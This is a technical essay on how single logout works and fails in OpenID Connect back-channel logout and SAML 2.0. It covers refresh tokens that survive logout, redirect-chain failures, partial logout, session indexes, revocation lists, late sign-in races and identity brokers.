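When everything has worked, the provider has a 200 reply from each application. This is better evidence than front-channel logout can offer, because it shows that a server received the message and reported acting on it. But the provider cannot verify that the session ended, because it has no access to the application's session records. If a logout address returned 200 to every request without deleting any sessions, the provider's log would still show every logout as successful.

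An application can mistakenly return a 200 while the user's session is still alive. As in front-channel logout, a request counts as successful if the user was already signed out. If the application never stored the sid with the session, it may find no session matching the request and treat the user as signed out. A 200 also covers only the kinds of session that the application can end. Jones and Bradley ask developers to state whether their software can log out native applications, such as phone apps, or only web ones. The practical test is to sign in, trigger the logout at the identity provider and then try the old session cookie again.

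### Refresh tokens after logout

The application may still hold a refresh token when its session ends. Jones and Bradley say that refresh tokens issued without offline_access should be revoked when the session is logged out, while those issued with it "normally SHOULD NOT be revoked". In internet standards, "should" allows exceptions for good reasons, unlike "must". Jones and Bradley list this rule among the steps that follow a logout message, but do not specify whether the application or the identity provider should revoke the tokens.

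In the first section's example, the expenses application could therefore still read the employee's calendar for the rest of the 30 days, even if the back-channel logout at 10:30 worked perfectly.

Jones and Bradley give no reason for the distinction, but it follows from the purpose of offline access. If signing out also revoked offline_access tokens, a service that backs up files overnight would stop whenever its user signed out, and the separate permission would be useless. *Messages*, a 2012 discussion in the working group's issue tracker, records how the group arrived at the distinction. One contributor described the practice at AOL, where an ordinary refresh token lasted as long as the user's session at the identity provider and ended when she signed out. An application that needed her data while she was away had to request offline_access, which gave it a token independent of the session.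 The group adopted a proposal based on this practice in October 2012.

The original proposal required the user to agree explicitly each time an application asked for offline access, and consent saved from an earlier occasion did not count. One member of the group objected that this ignored the needs of companies, for example when a personnel department fetches addresses to send out pay slips, and the group relaxed the wording. An employee may therefore have offline tokens in her name that she never approved and does not know about.

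Identity providers follow the rule in practice. Auth0's *Refresh Token with Token Flow (/oauth/token) Still Works after Back-Channel Logout Invalidates* tells customers that their refresh tokens still work after a back-channel logout and quotes the specification as the reason. Developers have had little other guidance. Mlnarik (2021), in *Logout of offline session logic*, asked fellow Keycloak developers why their software handled these logouts as it did, and found only this one passage on offline tokens in the specification.

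### The single sign-off proposal

The rule entered the draft between August 2016 and March 2017, with a note that it was still undecided whether a logout token should also be able to signal that offline tokens were to be revoked. That signal would probably have gone in the empty braces after the event name.

Lodderstedt argued that the signal was unnecessary because an identity provider can revoke its refresh tokens at any time, and any application that uses them must be able to handle this.

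Ghasemisharif and colleagues objected to the rule itself. They were studying what happens after an attacker takes over someone's account at an identity provider, and they feared that the attacker could keep access through the offline tokens, especially since many websites have flawed access controls. They also opposed the extra signal, because every option makes a specification harder to implement and they expected applications to handle it inconsistently. They objected on similar grounds to the choice between one session and all of them, because a user in an emergency might choose wrongly.

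The proposed alternative, single sign-off, has no options. The user first changes her password at the identity provider and completes a second authentication step if she has one set up. The provider then ends all her sessions there, revokes all relevant refresh tokens and withdraws the permissions she has granted to applications. It also sends each application a signed revocation token, at an address registered as revocation_uri. The token contains iss, sub, aud, iat and an exp that is always 0. It has no sid, so it cannot identify a particular session.

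An application that receives a valid token ends all the user's sessions on every device and invalidates all access tokens. It then locks the account until the user signs in again through the identity provider and, if the application also accepts passwords, sets a new password. If the application is an identity provider for other applications, it passes the revocation on to them.

Ghasemisharif and colleagues presented this design to start a discussion and left the implementation for later. Some details would need repair. They tell applications to validate the revocation token like an ID token, but an application that did so literally would reject it as expired, because an exp of 0 is a date in 1970. They also exempt applications whose ID tokens have expired from notification. Sessions usually outlast their ID tokens, so this exemption would leave out many of the sessions that matter most.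 Elsewhere in the paper they describe notifying every application associated with the account, which is presumably what they intended.

The proposal also lets whoever controls the account lock its owner out of everything. Ghasemisharif and colleagues reply that an attacker has little reason to do this, because it would also lock out the attacker and alert the owner, who could then recover the account. This argument is convincing for an attacker who wants to keep access unnoticed, but less so for one who only wants to cause disruption.

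### Ordinary logout and compromise

The working group closed its open question in 2022 without adding the signal. During the final round of comments, someone noticed that the note was still in the draft and assumed it had to be changed or removed before publication. The issue tracker entry, *revoking offline_access refresh tokens*, records that the issue was resolved by removing the note. The rule did not change then or in the 2023 corrections. Lodderstedt's position prevailed in effect. An identity provider may revoke offline tokens, but there is no standard way to request this in a logout token.

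The rule is right for ordinary logout. People who sign out at the end of a working day do not want to cancel their backups, and an application that lost its permission every evening would have to ask for it again every morning. Single sign-off, which begins with a change of password, would be far too drastic here, but Ghasemisharif and colleagues never meant it for ordinary logout.

After a compromise, the default of leaving some refresh tokens valid at logout is wrong, though the damage depends on who holds the token. In an ordinary web application, the refresh token is stored on the application's server, and an intruder who has lost his session cannot easily use it unless the application has a flaw. If the intruder signed in through a phone app or a program on his own computer, he holds the token himself and can obtain new access tokens until the provider refuses. The same applies to an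 AI agent that holds its own refresh token. Because agents often work when no user is present, they are likely to have the kind of token that logout normally leaves valid.

The word "normally" allows the provider to revoke these tokens in an emergency, and AOL's practice in 2012 already included revoking offline tokens when a user changed her password. But someone has to revoke them separately from the logout. At Auth0, revoking a refresh token also sends no logout message and leaves the Auth0 session open, according to *Revoking Refresh Token does Not Trigger Backchannel Session Logout*. An administrator who performs only one of the two operations may therefore leave either the tokens valid or the session open. Ghasemisharif and colleagues are right that a single command without choices would prevent this mistake, and an identity provider could offer one today by combining revocation with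 logout tokens that contain only sub.

Such a command would still do less than single sign-off inside the application. Some applications issue their own refresh tokens, for example to their phone apps, and the identity provider cannot revoke tokens it did not issue. Others let users set a local password, and an intruder who has set one can sign in again after the logout without going through the identity provider. Single sign-off addresses this by locking the account until its owner returns and chooses a new password, whereas Jones and Bradley ask the application only to end the sessions.

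## Single logout in SAML

SAML 2.0, the current version of the older XML-based sign-in standard, dates from March 2005 and has its own single logout protocol. The protocol is meant to end the identity-provider session and every application session that came from it, and it requires each application to reply.

OASIS (2005), the standards body responsible for SAML, defines the logout messages in the core specification. A companion document on profiles, which are procedures for using the messages, sets out the steps of a logout. The messages can travel through the user's browser or directly between servers, and this choice largely determines which sessions remain active when an application fails.

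### The logout request

Either side can ask the other to end a session by sending a LogoutRequest. This one resembles a sample published in OneLogin's *logout request*, with the signature and some technical attributes left out:

```
<LogoutRequest ID="request-7f3a" Version="2.0"
    IssueInstant="2026-10-07T10:30:00Z"
    NotOnOrAfter="2026-10-07T10:35:00Z">
  <Issuer>https://login.example.net</Issuer>
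  <NameID Format="urn:oasis:names:tc:SAML:1.1:nameid-format:emailAddress">
    employee@example.com
  </NameID>
  <SessionIndex>employee-session-42</SessionIndex>
</LogoutRequest>
```

In a logout request, NameID identifies the user and SessionIndex identifies one of the user's sessions, like sub and sid in OpenID Connect. If the identity provider leaves out SessionIndex, the application must end all of that user's sessions. An application that sends a request to the identity provider must include at least one SessionIndex. The sender can also give a reason for the logout, such as a decision by the user or an administrator.

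NotOnOrAfter gives the time at which the logout request expires. It also helps the application handle messages that arrive in the wrong order. Suppose the identity provider issues an assertion for the employee and ends her session a moment later, but the application receives the logout request first. Without a special rule, the late assertion would open a new session. To prevent this, OASIS requires the application to apply the logout to any matching assertion that arrives before the request expires. It also advises identity providers to keep the request valid at least as long as the latest assertion for that session.

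### Starting from an application or from the identity provider

If the employee clicks "log out" in the expenses application and the application supports single logout, the procedure has five steps:

1. The expenses application sends a LogoutRequest to the identity provider.
2. The identity provider checks the sender, finds the session and works out which other applications received assertions during it.
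3. It sends each of those applications a LogoutRequest of its own.
4. Each application ends its session and returns a LogoutResponse with a status code.
5. The identity provider ends its own session and sends the expenses application a LogoutResponse with the overall result.

When the logout starts at the identity provider, the procedure begins at step 2 and includes every application. The identity provider sends no final response, because no application requested the logout. OASIS lists possible reasons for such a logout: the user or another trusted party requests it, a time limit has passed, or the identity provider has determined that the user's credentials may have been compromised.

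Descriptions of the protocol differ on when the application that starts a logout and the identity provider should end their own sessions. OASIS says the identity provider should contact the other applications before ending its own session. In Shibboleth's account, the initiating application keeps its session until the final response arrives. In *Logout in Single Sign-on Systems*, a 2013 study of Finnish university services, Suoranta, Tontti and colleagues describe a sequence in which both sessions end before the identity provider contacts any other application. They complain that SAML's profiles make conflicting suggestions about the order, which matters mainly when an application doesn't respond.

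### Browser messages and SOAP messages

In SAML, a binding is a way of carrying a message. With the Redirect binding, the sender puts the message in a web address and redirects the browser there. With the POST binding, the browser submits the message as a form. The sender must sign the message in both cases. With the SOAP binding, one server sends the message directly to another and receives the reply over the same connection.

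| | Redirect or POST | SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| Needs the user's browser | yes | no |
| Application receives its session cookie | yes, unless the browser withholds it | no |
| Identity provider must keep sessions on its server | not always | yes |
| One application does not answer | later applications may get no request | the provider can go on to the next |

OASIS recommends that an application start the logout through the browser if the user is present. The identity provider can then send the browser to applications that need their cookies and use SOAP for the rest. If the application starts with SOAP, the identity provider has no browser to send, so it must use SOAP for every other application.

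Shibboleth's *SAML 2.0 SingleLogoutService* describes how its service provider software handles logout requests sent through the browser and over SOAP. When a request arrives through the browser, the software compares it with the active session and can notify the application through the browser or directly. When a request arrives over SOAP, the software has to find the sessions from the contents of the message and can notify the application only directly. An application that recognises its sessions only by their cookies would need changes before it could respond to a direct notification.

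### Four applications in a redirect chain

Suppose the employee has signed in to four applications: expenses, payroll, travel and training. At 10:30 she signs out at the identity provider, which contacts the applications in that order using the Redirect binding. The browser goes to the expenses application, which ends its session and sends the browser back with a LogoutResponse. The identity provider then sends the browser to payroll, whose server is down.

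The browser waits and eventually shows a connection error. It never returns to the identity provider, so the travel and training applications never receive a logout request. Shibboleth's developers note that in this failure neither the identity provider nor the application can tell the user what happened, because neither controls the page. The employee sees an error that doesn't mention the logout or the three applications where she is still signed in. Payroll may accept her cookie again when its server recovers, if its sessions survived the outage.

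OASIS asks the identity provider to try the remaining applications even if one attempt fails. If the browser does not return to the identity provider, the provider could still reach the travel and training applications by SOAP, but only if they accept SOAP and the provider's software detects that the browser is gone.

The identity-provider session may also survive. If the provider follows the OASIS order, it has not yet ended its own session, so anyone at the laptop can open further applications without a password. If it ended its session first, opening a new application will require a password. She may take this as proof that the logout worked, although her payroll, travel and training sessions are still open.

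The result can be worse if the employee starts the logout from the expenses application. Suppose that application waits for the final response before it deletes its session, and the identity provider also ends its own session last. If payroll is the next application in the chain and doesn't respond, all five of her sessions are still open after she clicks "log out".

An application can interrupt the chain of logout requests even if it responds. According to Ping Identity's *Single logout*, if one site returns an error to PingFederate, a commercial identity provider, other sites might not receive their requests. The user then sees an error message.

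### The same logout in parallel frames

The identity provider can avoid the chain by using parallel iframes, as in OpenID Connect's front-channel logout. A failure in payroll then affects only its own frame. SimpleSAMLphp, an open-source SAML system, offers this method as a setting for identity providers.

| | Redirect chain, provider ends its session last | Redirect chain, provider ends its session first | Parallel frames |
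|---|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | works | ended | ended |
| Expenses | ended | ended | ended |
| Payroll | may work after the outage | may work after the outage | may work after the outage |
| Travel | works | works | ended |
| Training | works | works | ended |
| What the user sees | connection error | connection error | a warning that some logout failed |

The warning is possible because each application sends its LogoutResponse back to the identity provider through its frame. Front-channel logout in OpenID Connect has no such reply. In *Single logout problem, using simplesamlphp 1.17.2 IDP*, Guntin (2019) reported that after logging out of one application, a SimpleSAMLphp user was shown a list of two others and asked whether to log out of them as well. Five seconds after the user answered "yes", the page displayed a message that it could not log out of one or more services, with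 advice to close the browser.

The advice to close the browser to log out is now weak. Shibboleth's *LogoutConfiguration* warns that most browsers do not clear their cookies and storage when they close. Suoranta and colleagues note that even if they did, the session on the application's server could stay open until it timed out.

Frames also introduce failures that a redirect chain avoids. The browser may block an application's cookies in a frame because they are third-party there. A redirect chain avoids this by loading each application in turn as the top-level page. According to Shibboleth, the exchange generally fails when an application forbids other sites to frame its pages. When a customer tried to set up this kind of logout with Zoom, a reply in the developer forum thread *SAML Logout in iframe* explained that Zoom isn't intended to be displayed in an iframe.

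Shibboleth's developers believe that frames also make their logout page inaccessible to people with certain disabilities and that the page apparently cannot be made accessible, although hiding the results for each application may help.

### Partial logout

When the identity provider has ended its own session but could not confirm the logout at every other application, it reports this with two status codes, one inside the other:

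```
<Status>
  <StatusCode Value="urn:oasis:names:tc:SAML:2.0:status:Success">
    <StatusCode Value="urn:oasis:names:tc:SAML:2.0:status:PartialLogout"/>
  </StatusCode>
</Status>
```

The outer status code in a SAML logout response describes only the identity provider's own session. A developer who checks for "Success" and ignores the inner code will tell users that they have logged out everywhere even when the inner code is PartialLogout. A developer who reads both codes still cannot tell users which applications failed to log them out, because PartialLogout does not identify them.

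An identity provider can also return PartialLogout without trying to contact any applications. Version 2.4 of Shibboleth's identity provider never sent them logout requests. It ended its own session and normally reported a partial logout if the user appeared to have sessions elsewhere.

### Identifiers that do not match

Signing out can fail even when every server is running, because the NameID in the logout request must match the one in the original assertion. In a corrected draft of the core specification, OASIS (2009) defines a match as identical content and attributes, including the format. If the employee signed in to payroll as employee@example.com and the logout request identifies her by her staff number, the two do not match, even though both identifiers are hers.

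IBM's *SAML partial single logout* describes a case in its Tivoli identity software. Users had signed in with email addresses, but at logout the software could not find the identifier format in the session and assumed the default, a persistent identifier. It looked for the user in a database of persistent identifiers, which was empty, so it could not determine which applications to contact and reported a partial logout. The fix was to record the email format at sign-in.

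SessionIndex has also caused confusion. In November 2005, eight months after SAML 2.0 appeared, Cahill told the SAML committee in *Potential Errata* (2005) that the definition of SessionIndex for logout requests was inadequate. He proposed stating that the value in a logout request must correspond to the SessionIndex in the assertion that opened the session. OASIS's *SAML Version 2.0 Errata 05* (2012) includes a clarification of this point.

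SAML has a separate message for terminating the use of a NameID between an identity provider and an application. The 2005 text allowed the recipient to end the user's active sessions on receiving this message, but the same errata advise against doing so in general. When an employee leaves, an administrator who wants to end all activity must send the logout request first, because OASIS forbids sending one after the termination message.

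### Applications with no logout address

Applications and identity providers publish their addresses and keys in files called metadata. An application that accepts logout messages lists the address for them in an element called SingleLogoutService. If the element is missing, the identity provider has no address to send a logout request to, so that application's session stays open.

Many applications probably omit single logout because of default settings. SAML logout is optional in Spring Security, a widely used Java framework, and developers must enable it for each identity-provider registration, according to Spring. Other applications have one entry in the metadata but run under several host names. A working group at Internet2, a US research and education network, advised such applications to avoid single logout in most cases, because a logout at one host name does not cover the others.

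An application without a logout address can also cause an error by starting a logout, because the identity provider has no address to which it can return the LogoutResponse. The working group warned that some software sends logout requests automatically under some conditions, so an application may start a logout that its developers did not plan.

### The asynchronous extension

When a logout starts at an application, it is unclear whether the application or the identity provider should show the user the result. OASIS's *SAML V2.0 Asynchronous Single Logout Profile Extension Version 1.0* (2012) resolves this with a marker in the LogoutRequest that assigns the task to the identity provider. The identity provider processes the request as usual but must not send a LogoutResponse. The browser stays on the identity provider's page, which must show the user whether the logout succeeded.

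Shibboleth's software for applications has included the marker by default since version 2.5. This makes sense because only the identity provider receives the other applications' responses. But the first application gets no confirmation, so it should delete its own session before sending the request.

Shibboleth's current identity provider also has a setting, idp.logout.assumeAsync, that makes it treat logout requests as if they contained the marker. This is useful for applications that send logout requests but cannot handle the messages that come back. An administrator can remove such an application's logout addresses from the metadata, and its requests will no longer cause errors. However, a logout started elsewhere will then never reach that application, so its users will stay signed in there after a single logout.

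### The Shibboleth developers' objections

The strongest criticism of single logout comes from the Shibboleth developers, who build software for it. They wrote their warning for version 2, whose identity provider had no meaningful single logout, but they based it on experience with similar protocols and on reports from universities that had tested an add-on.

The developers argue that the logout button misleads users, who have learned to expect it to sign them out of only the application they are using. The student in the first section loses her course registration this way when she logs out of the library. An organisation could put an identical, distinctive logout button in every application and teach people what it does, but the developers consider this practically impossible because outside vendors will not build a different button for each customer. Some organisations therefore want only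 the applications they control to be able to start a single logout, but users would then have to learn which buttons do so.

The developers also reject the compromise of ending only the current application's session and the identity-provider session, and they accuse applications that do this of "looking out only for themselves". The compromise stops anyone from reopening the current application without a password, but it leaves the sessions at every other application open, and the user probably can't tell which applications those are.

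The University of Illinois' *Shibboleth, How to configure Shibboleth logout behavior* recommends this compromise, which it calls "single sign-in and multiple sign-out". Besides the risk to unsaved work, the university argues that full single logout is hard to carry out and that some applications, including some cloud services, will not act on logout requests. Shibboleth's developers later added a similar feature in version 2.4. They said its only benefit was confining the damage to applications the user had already opened, whose owners could then set short time limits.

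The compromise is therefore better than ending one application's session and leaving the identity provider's open, but it does nothing for an application the user has forgotten about.

### Shared computers and stolen accounts

Leaving sessions open is the greater danger on a shared computer. Gietz and Hübner (2024), in *Logout-Propagation mit Shibboleth IdP in Proxy-Szenarien*, a talk to German university network staff, argue that unused open sessions are a security problem because an attacker can hijack them. Suoranta and colleagues consider working single logout extremely important for students at shared computers in a university library, for example, but accept that ending one application's session is often more practical on a personal computer.

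They also disagree with the Shibboleth developers about what users expect. Citing two usability studies, they report that people who use single sign-on expect single logout too, while the Shibboleth developers say the opposite, apparently from experience. Both may be right about different users, in which case neither kind of logout will match everyone's expectations. It seems better to choose based on the type of computer. Logout on a library computer should end every session by default, while on a personal laptop the user can be asked first.

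Identity providers now commonly ask users whether they want to be logged out of other applications as well. Internet2's working group wanted identity providers to offer some form of logout because applications require logout links and customers demand them. Organisations disagreed about what the identity provider should do, so the group did not prescribe this, but it suggested that the provider could end its own session and then offer to log the user out elsewhere. Apereo, which develops CAS, another open-source sign-on system, is more optimistic than Shibboleth. Its *Logout and Single Logout (SLO)* describes single logout as a best-effort process but reports that it works well in many cases.

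After a compromise, an administrator starts the logout, so the objection about confused users no longer applies. The browser bindings are little help, since the administrator's browser doesn't have the user's cookies. SOAP needs no browser, but the application has to find the session without the user's cookie. The Shibboleth developers judged SOAP the method most likely to succeed, provided that applications were changed to do this, but they added that many application developers were unwilling to make the change.

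### What Shibboleth supports now

Shibboleth supports single logout, and statements that it does not are out of date. According to Shibboleth, its identity provider gained the feature in version 3.2.0, and versions 3 and 4 have since reached end of life. Version 5, the supported version, ends the identity-provider session when the user opens the logout page, then lists the applications she has used and offers to log her out of them. If she agrees, it contacts them through parallel iframes and uses SOAP where possible.

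Shibboleth's developers still advise administrators not to rely on single logout. The logout page can show a green tick or a red cross for each application, but the developers expect many of these results to be wrong and generally recommend hiding them. Single logout also requires the identity provider to keep a list of each user's applications. New installations turn this setting on by default, but it is otherwise off unless someone enables it, so an organisation that upgraded from an older version should check. The provider removes an application from the list after a set time, because it has no information about how long the application's session lasts. A later logout request from that application is then likely to fail.

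The Shibboleth project warns at the top of its single logout page that the feature is "deeply imperfect" and "has no future." The warning was still there in July 2026. The project also tells administrators not to treat single logout as a security feature.

Support for single logout is weakest in an emergency, when an administrator may need to end a user's sessions without the user's browser. In version 5 of Shibboleth's identity provider, an administrator can end the identity-provider session this way but not the application sessions, and the developers write that this is all that will ever be practical. Shibboleth's current software for applications accepts logout requests by SOAP, but Shibboleth's *Expected SP Changes from V3* lists back-channel single logout among the features likely to disappear in version 4 of that software. Version 4 is still in testing, and *Shibboleth Service Provider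 V4 Alpha 2 now available* (Cantor, 2026) announced its second trial release in June. If the removal goes ahead, organisations that adopt version 4 will lose the only SAML method that can end an application session without the user's browser.

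## How an application finds and ends its own sessions

When the identity provider sends a logout message directly to the application's server, the application has to find the session without the user's cookie. The message identifies the employee's session as employee-session-42, but the expenses application stores sessions under its own random IDs. Hers, say 9c1f, appears only in the application's session store and in her browser's cookie.

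### The session index

The application can solve this with an index, a table that lists its own session numbers under the identity provider's identifiers. It has to fill the table at sign-in, when it has both the ID token and the new session number. In outline:

```
when a sign-in succeeds:
    id = new random session number
    sessions[id] = the user's data
    add id to by_sid[iss, sid]
    add id to by_sub[iss, sub]

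when a valid logout message arrives:
    if it contains a sid:  ids = by_sid[iss, sid]
    otherwise:             ids = by_sub[iss, sub]
    for each id in ids:
        delete sessions[id]
        remove id from both tables
```

The issuer is part of the key because Jones and Bradley require a sid to be unique only within one identity provider. Each entry holds a set of numbers because one identity-provider session can lead to several application sessions. If the employee deletes the expenses application's cookie and opens the application again, she gets a second session with the same sid, and the first stays in the store.

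The lookup works only if the logout token contains the same sid as the ID token. A contributor to the OpenID Connect issue tracker complained in *backchannel logout spec doesn't have requirement that 'sid' in id_token & logout_token match* that readers have to work this out for themselves. Identifiers can also stop matching in SAML. *Recovered*, a bug report by t0xic0der, describes a user who logged out of two applications, signed in to both again and then could not log out because an application sent an identifier that the identity provider did not recognize.

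The application must also remove entries when a session ends in another way, such as by timeout. A developer's test that created many sessions ran out of memory because old entries stayed in a similar table, according to *OutOfMemory in SessionRegistryImpl (Spring Security Adapter Config)*, a post in the Keycloak forum.

Spring Security's *OIDC Logout* describes the Java framework's built-in index, OidcSessionRegistry, which links the provider's session identifier to the application's at sign-in. Java's standard web interface gives no direct access to the session store, so when a logout token arrives, the framework sends itself an internal logout request for each session it finds in the index.

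That internal request must carry a cookie with the same name and encoding as the browser's. The default name is JSESSIONID, but Spring Session, an add-on for keeping sessions in a shared store, names its cookie SESSION. A developer who combines the two must change the default, or the logout will not end the session. In Spring Security's *Add Spring Session support to OIDC Back-Channel Logout*, a developer reported that sessions stored in Redis, a shared data store, survived a logout because the internal request did not encode the cookie value in Base64.

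### Stored and self-contained sessions

An index is useful only if there is a record to delete. Many applications keep no session records. They put the user's identity and an expiry time in the cookie itself, which they sign or encrypt so that nobody can alter it. On each request, the server verifies the cookie and reads the user's identity from it.

Applications commonly keep session data in a browser cookie by default. Microsoft's web framework ASP.NET Core stores all session data in a protected cookie, according to Duende Software's *Server-Side Sessions*, and express-openid-connect, Auth0's sign-in library for the Express framework, keeps its session in an encrypted cookie. With this design, the application needs no session database, and any of its servers can handle any request.

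However, the cookie remains valid whatever happens elsewhere. Anderson warns in *Use cookie authentication without ASP.NET Core Identity* that a user stays signed in while the cookie is valid, even if an administrator has disabled the account. The application also cannot delete the cookie in response to a back-channel message, because its reply goes to the identity provider's server, not the user's browser.

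| | Session stored on the server | Self-contained cookie | Self-contained cookie and a list of revoked sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie contains | a random number | the user's data and an expiry time | the user's data and an expiry time |
| Work on each request | find the session record | verify the cookie | verify the cookie and search the list |
| Application stores | every live session | nothing | every session revoked recently |
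| Logout message takes effect | on the next request | not before the cookie expires | on the next request |

Some products avoid the problem by requiring server-side sessions. For example, the logout endpoint in Duende Software's component for browser applications works only if the developer has turned them on, according to the company's *BFF Back-Channel Logout Endpoint*.

Even an ordinary logout in the browser can leave a copied credential valid. In February 2025 Siemens disclosed that several of its industrial automation products did not correctly invalidate sessions at logout, so an attacker with a session token could keep using it. CIRCL's *CWE 613* lists the flaw as CVE-2024-45386. The cause is unclear from the summary, but the same thing would happen if an application used a self-contained token and only told the browser to delete it at logout.

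### Checking requests against a list of revoked sessions

An application can keep self-contained cookies and still act on a logout message if it records which sessions it should no longer accept. When express-openid-connect receives a valid logout token, it stores one entry under the sid and another under the sub. It looks for both entries on every authenticated request, and if it finds either, it invalidates the session and clears the cookie. A token that contains both identifiers would therefore end all of the user's sessions in that application, although the specification requires ending only one.

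Each entry must last as long as the cookie could have remained valid. If the employee's session is removed from the list after an hour but her cookie lasts 24 hours, a thief who waits an hour can use the cookie again. By default, express-openid-connect keeps entries for the configured session length. In *openid connect back channel logout using azure redis cache and identityserver4*, a tutorial with sample code, damienbod (2018) kept entries for eight days and warned that a longer period or many sessions would make the cache grow.

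The list is usually small, though. Suppose 10,000 employees each sign out once a day, and the application keeps entries for eight days. The list then holds 80,000 entries under sid and 10,000 under sub, or about 18 megabytes if each takes 200 bytes. Looking up entries is a heavier load than storing them. If each employee makes 500 requests in an eight-hour day, the application performs 5 million lookups, about 174 per second, and each request has to wait for a reply from the store. Anderson warns that validating every user's cookie on every request can slow an application considerably.

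The shared list also becomes a single point of failure. If it is unavailable, the application must either refuse everyone or accept cookies it may have revoked.

A developer can reduce lookups by caching each answer for 30 seconds, but a revoked session may then last up to 30 seconds longer. The application can also check only before sensitive operations. *Surviving OIDC Back-Channel Logout*, a developer's blog post, similarly suggests checking access tokens with the identity provider before payments and data exports. In the expenses application, checking only before approvals would stop an intruder from approving a claim but not from reading old ones.

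The message also takes time to arrive. Auth0's *OIDC Back-Channel Logout* says that Auth0 queues logout requests and that heavy load may delay them slightly, but gives no figure. An open connection can add a much longer delay. Server-side Blazor, a Microsoft framework, keeps a connection open between the page and the server, and the sign-in state lasts as long as that connection. Microsoft describes a recheck every 30 minutes, so an intruder with an open page could keep working for up to half an hour after the application revoked his cookie, or longer if the recheck does not consult the list.

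### Sessions that survive a correct deletion

An application can delete the right record and still leave the user signed in, often because it has a second session layer. The Shibboleth project advised developers whose applications run behind its software either to rely on the Shibboleth session alone or to index their own sessions by the Shibboleth session identifier, which arrives in a header called Shib-Session-ID. Developers who keep their own sessions must also provide a script that the Shibboleth software can call at logout and that finds the session without a cookie. The advice dates from version 2, but any application with two session layers needs a similar link between them.

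Applications that run on several servers have a similar problem. A load balancer, which distributes requests among the servers, may send all of a user's requests to the same server so that it can keep the session in its own memory. The logout message comes from the identity provider, so it may go to a different server. With four servers and random distribution, it reaches the wrong one three times out of four. That server finds no session to end and may still report success.

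A developer in the forum thread *Keycloak backchannel logout* ran into this problem after writing a library that worked on a single server. Spring Security also keeps its index in memory unless the developer supplies another store. Auth0's *Class DefaultLogoutTokenHandler* shows that one of the company's ASP.NET Core libraries likewise keeps its list of revoked sessions in a memory cache by default. If that server restarts, the list is lost and a revoked cookie may work again. The usual remedy is a store that all the servers share. damienbod (2024), in *Implement OpenID Connect Back-Channel Logout using ASP.NET Core, Keycloak and .NET Aspire*, saves logout events in Redis, so whichever server receives the user's next request ends the session.

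The "remember me" option complicates logout in two ways. In ASP.NET Core, it makes the normal session cookie survive when the browser closes, so the application must keep that cookie on the revoked list for longer. Other applications use a separate cookie that opens a new session when the old one is gone. If logout deletes only the session record, the browser sends the second cookie and the application signs the user in again without contacting the identity provider.

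Credentials that the application issued itself, such as a phone app's token or an API key that a user created for a script or an AI agent, can also remain valid after a logout. The application should list phone tokens in its index alongside the web sessions. API keys are harder to handle because users expect them to keep working after an ordinary logout. An application could keep them active when the message contains a sid and suspend them when it contains only a sub, but nothing in the message shows whether an emergency prompted the logout.

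Published vulnerability records include several failures of this kind:

- CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists GHSA-fprx-3cv4-96vc, a flaw from July 2024 in software whose server gave the browser an authorization value at sign-in and did not invalidate the session at logout.
- GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes CVE-2024-27779, in which a session cookie for Fortinet's FortiSandbox could keep working after someone had deleted the administrator's account.
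- GitLab's *Liferay Portal and DXP does not properly expire sessions* describes a single logout interface that might fail to end the user's previous session, which an attacker could then reuse.

The FortiSandbox flaw is the most instructive for administrators because deleting an account seems more final than signing it out. An open session continues after the account is deleted unless the application checks on each request that the account still exists.

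### A sign-in that finishes after the logout

A logout message can also arrive too early, before the application has opened the session it should end. In this example, an intruder signed in at the identity provider at 09:40 with the employee's password. The expenses application takes a few seconds to load a user's settings before it opens a session.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:29:58 | The intruder opens the expenses application, and the identity provider sends back a code without asking for a password |
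| 10:29:59 | The application exchanges the code for an ID token and starts loading settings |
| 10:30:00 | An administrator ends all the employee's sessions at the identity provider |
| 10:30:01 | The logout token arrives, and the application finds no session to delete |
| 10:30:02 | The application finishes the sign-in and opens a session for the intruder |

With a 24-hour cookie, the intruder has access until the next morning. The identity provider has no reason to send a second logout message, since the first appeared to succeed. SAML covers this case with its rule that a logout also applies to assertions that arrive after it, but Jones and Bradley have no such rule for OpenID Connect. Auth0 tells applications to reject a logout token whose sid they do not recognise. An application that follows this advice literally would discard the message at 10:30:01. It should instead record the sid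 and refuse the session a second later.

A list of revoked sessions catches the late sign-in if the logout token contains its sid and the application stores the entry even when it finds no session. A token with only a sub requires something else, such as a "not valid before" time for each user:

```
when a valid logout message with only a sub arrives:
    not_before[iss, sub] = the later of its old value and the token's iat

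on every request:
    if the session's authentication time <= not_before[iss, sub]:
        end the session
```

The application has to compare the logout time with the time the user last authenticated at the identity provider. The intruder last authenticated at 09:40, before the logout, so this check shuts him out. Checking when his session began would let him in, because it began at 10:30:02, after the logout. The application can obtain the authentication time by including max_age in its sign-in request, and it must save that time with the session. When the employee authenticates again at 10:45, her new session passes the check.

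Anderson describes a similar method, in which the application stores a LastChanged value for each user, copies it into the cookie at sign-in and rejects any cookie whose value is out of date. If a logout also changed the value, all of the user's existing cookies would fail at once. But the late sign-in would copy the new value at 10:30:02 and its cookie would pass, so changing LastChanged is not enough on its own to end that session.

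The Express library has a more serious problem with tokens that contain only a sub. According to Auth0's *Interface BackchannelLogoutOptions*, the library deletes a user's sub entry when that user next signs in, so that an old logout does not end the new session. In the example, the intruder's late sign-in would delete the entry meant to stop it. Even without a race, the employee would delete the entry by signing in again at 10:45, and any older self-contained cookie would become valid again if its sid was not on the list. These consequences follow from the documented defaults, not from a reported incident, and developers can replace the functions involved. A "not valid before" time avoids both problems because it can stay in place when the user signs in again.

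### Passing a logout through a broker

A broker is a service, such as Auth0, that accepts sign-ins from one identity provider and acts as the identity provider for other applications. The broker cannot simply forward a logout token from above. The token names the broker as its audience, and the applications below trust only the broker's signature. To pass the logout on, the broker has to:

1. validate the token and use its sub or sid to find the broker's own session;
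2. find the applications that signed in through that session;
3. end its own session and send each application a new logout token, signed by the broker and containing the identifiers that the application received from it.

The broker therefore needs two indexes, one that maps the upstream session to its own and one that maps its own session to the applications. Jones and Bradley call passing the logout on "desirable" but do not require it or set a time limit for it.

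Some products pass on logouts in only one direction. Ping Identity's *backchannel logout* states that Advanced Identity Cloud supports back-channel logout as an identity provider but not as a relying application. Advanced Identity Cloud therefore does not pass on a logout from the provider above it. IBM's *Single logout for OIDC applications* states that the company's single logout does not end the session at an upstream identity provider or reach SAML applications. An administrator who uses a broker should therefore end the user's sessions at both the broker and the provider above it.

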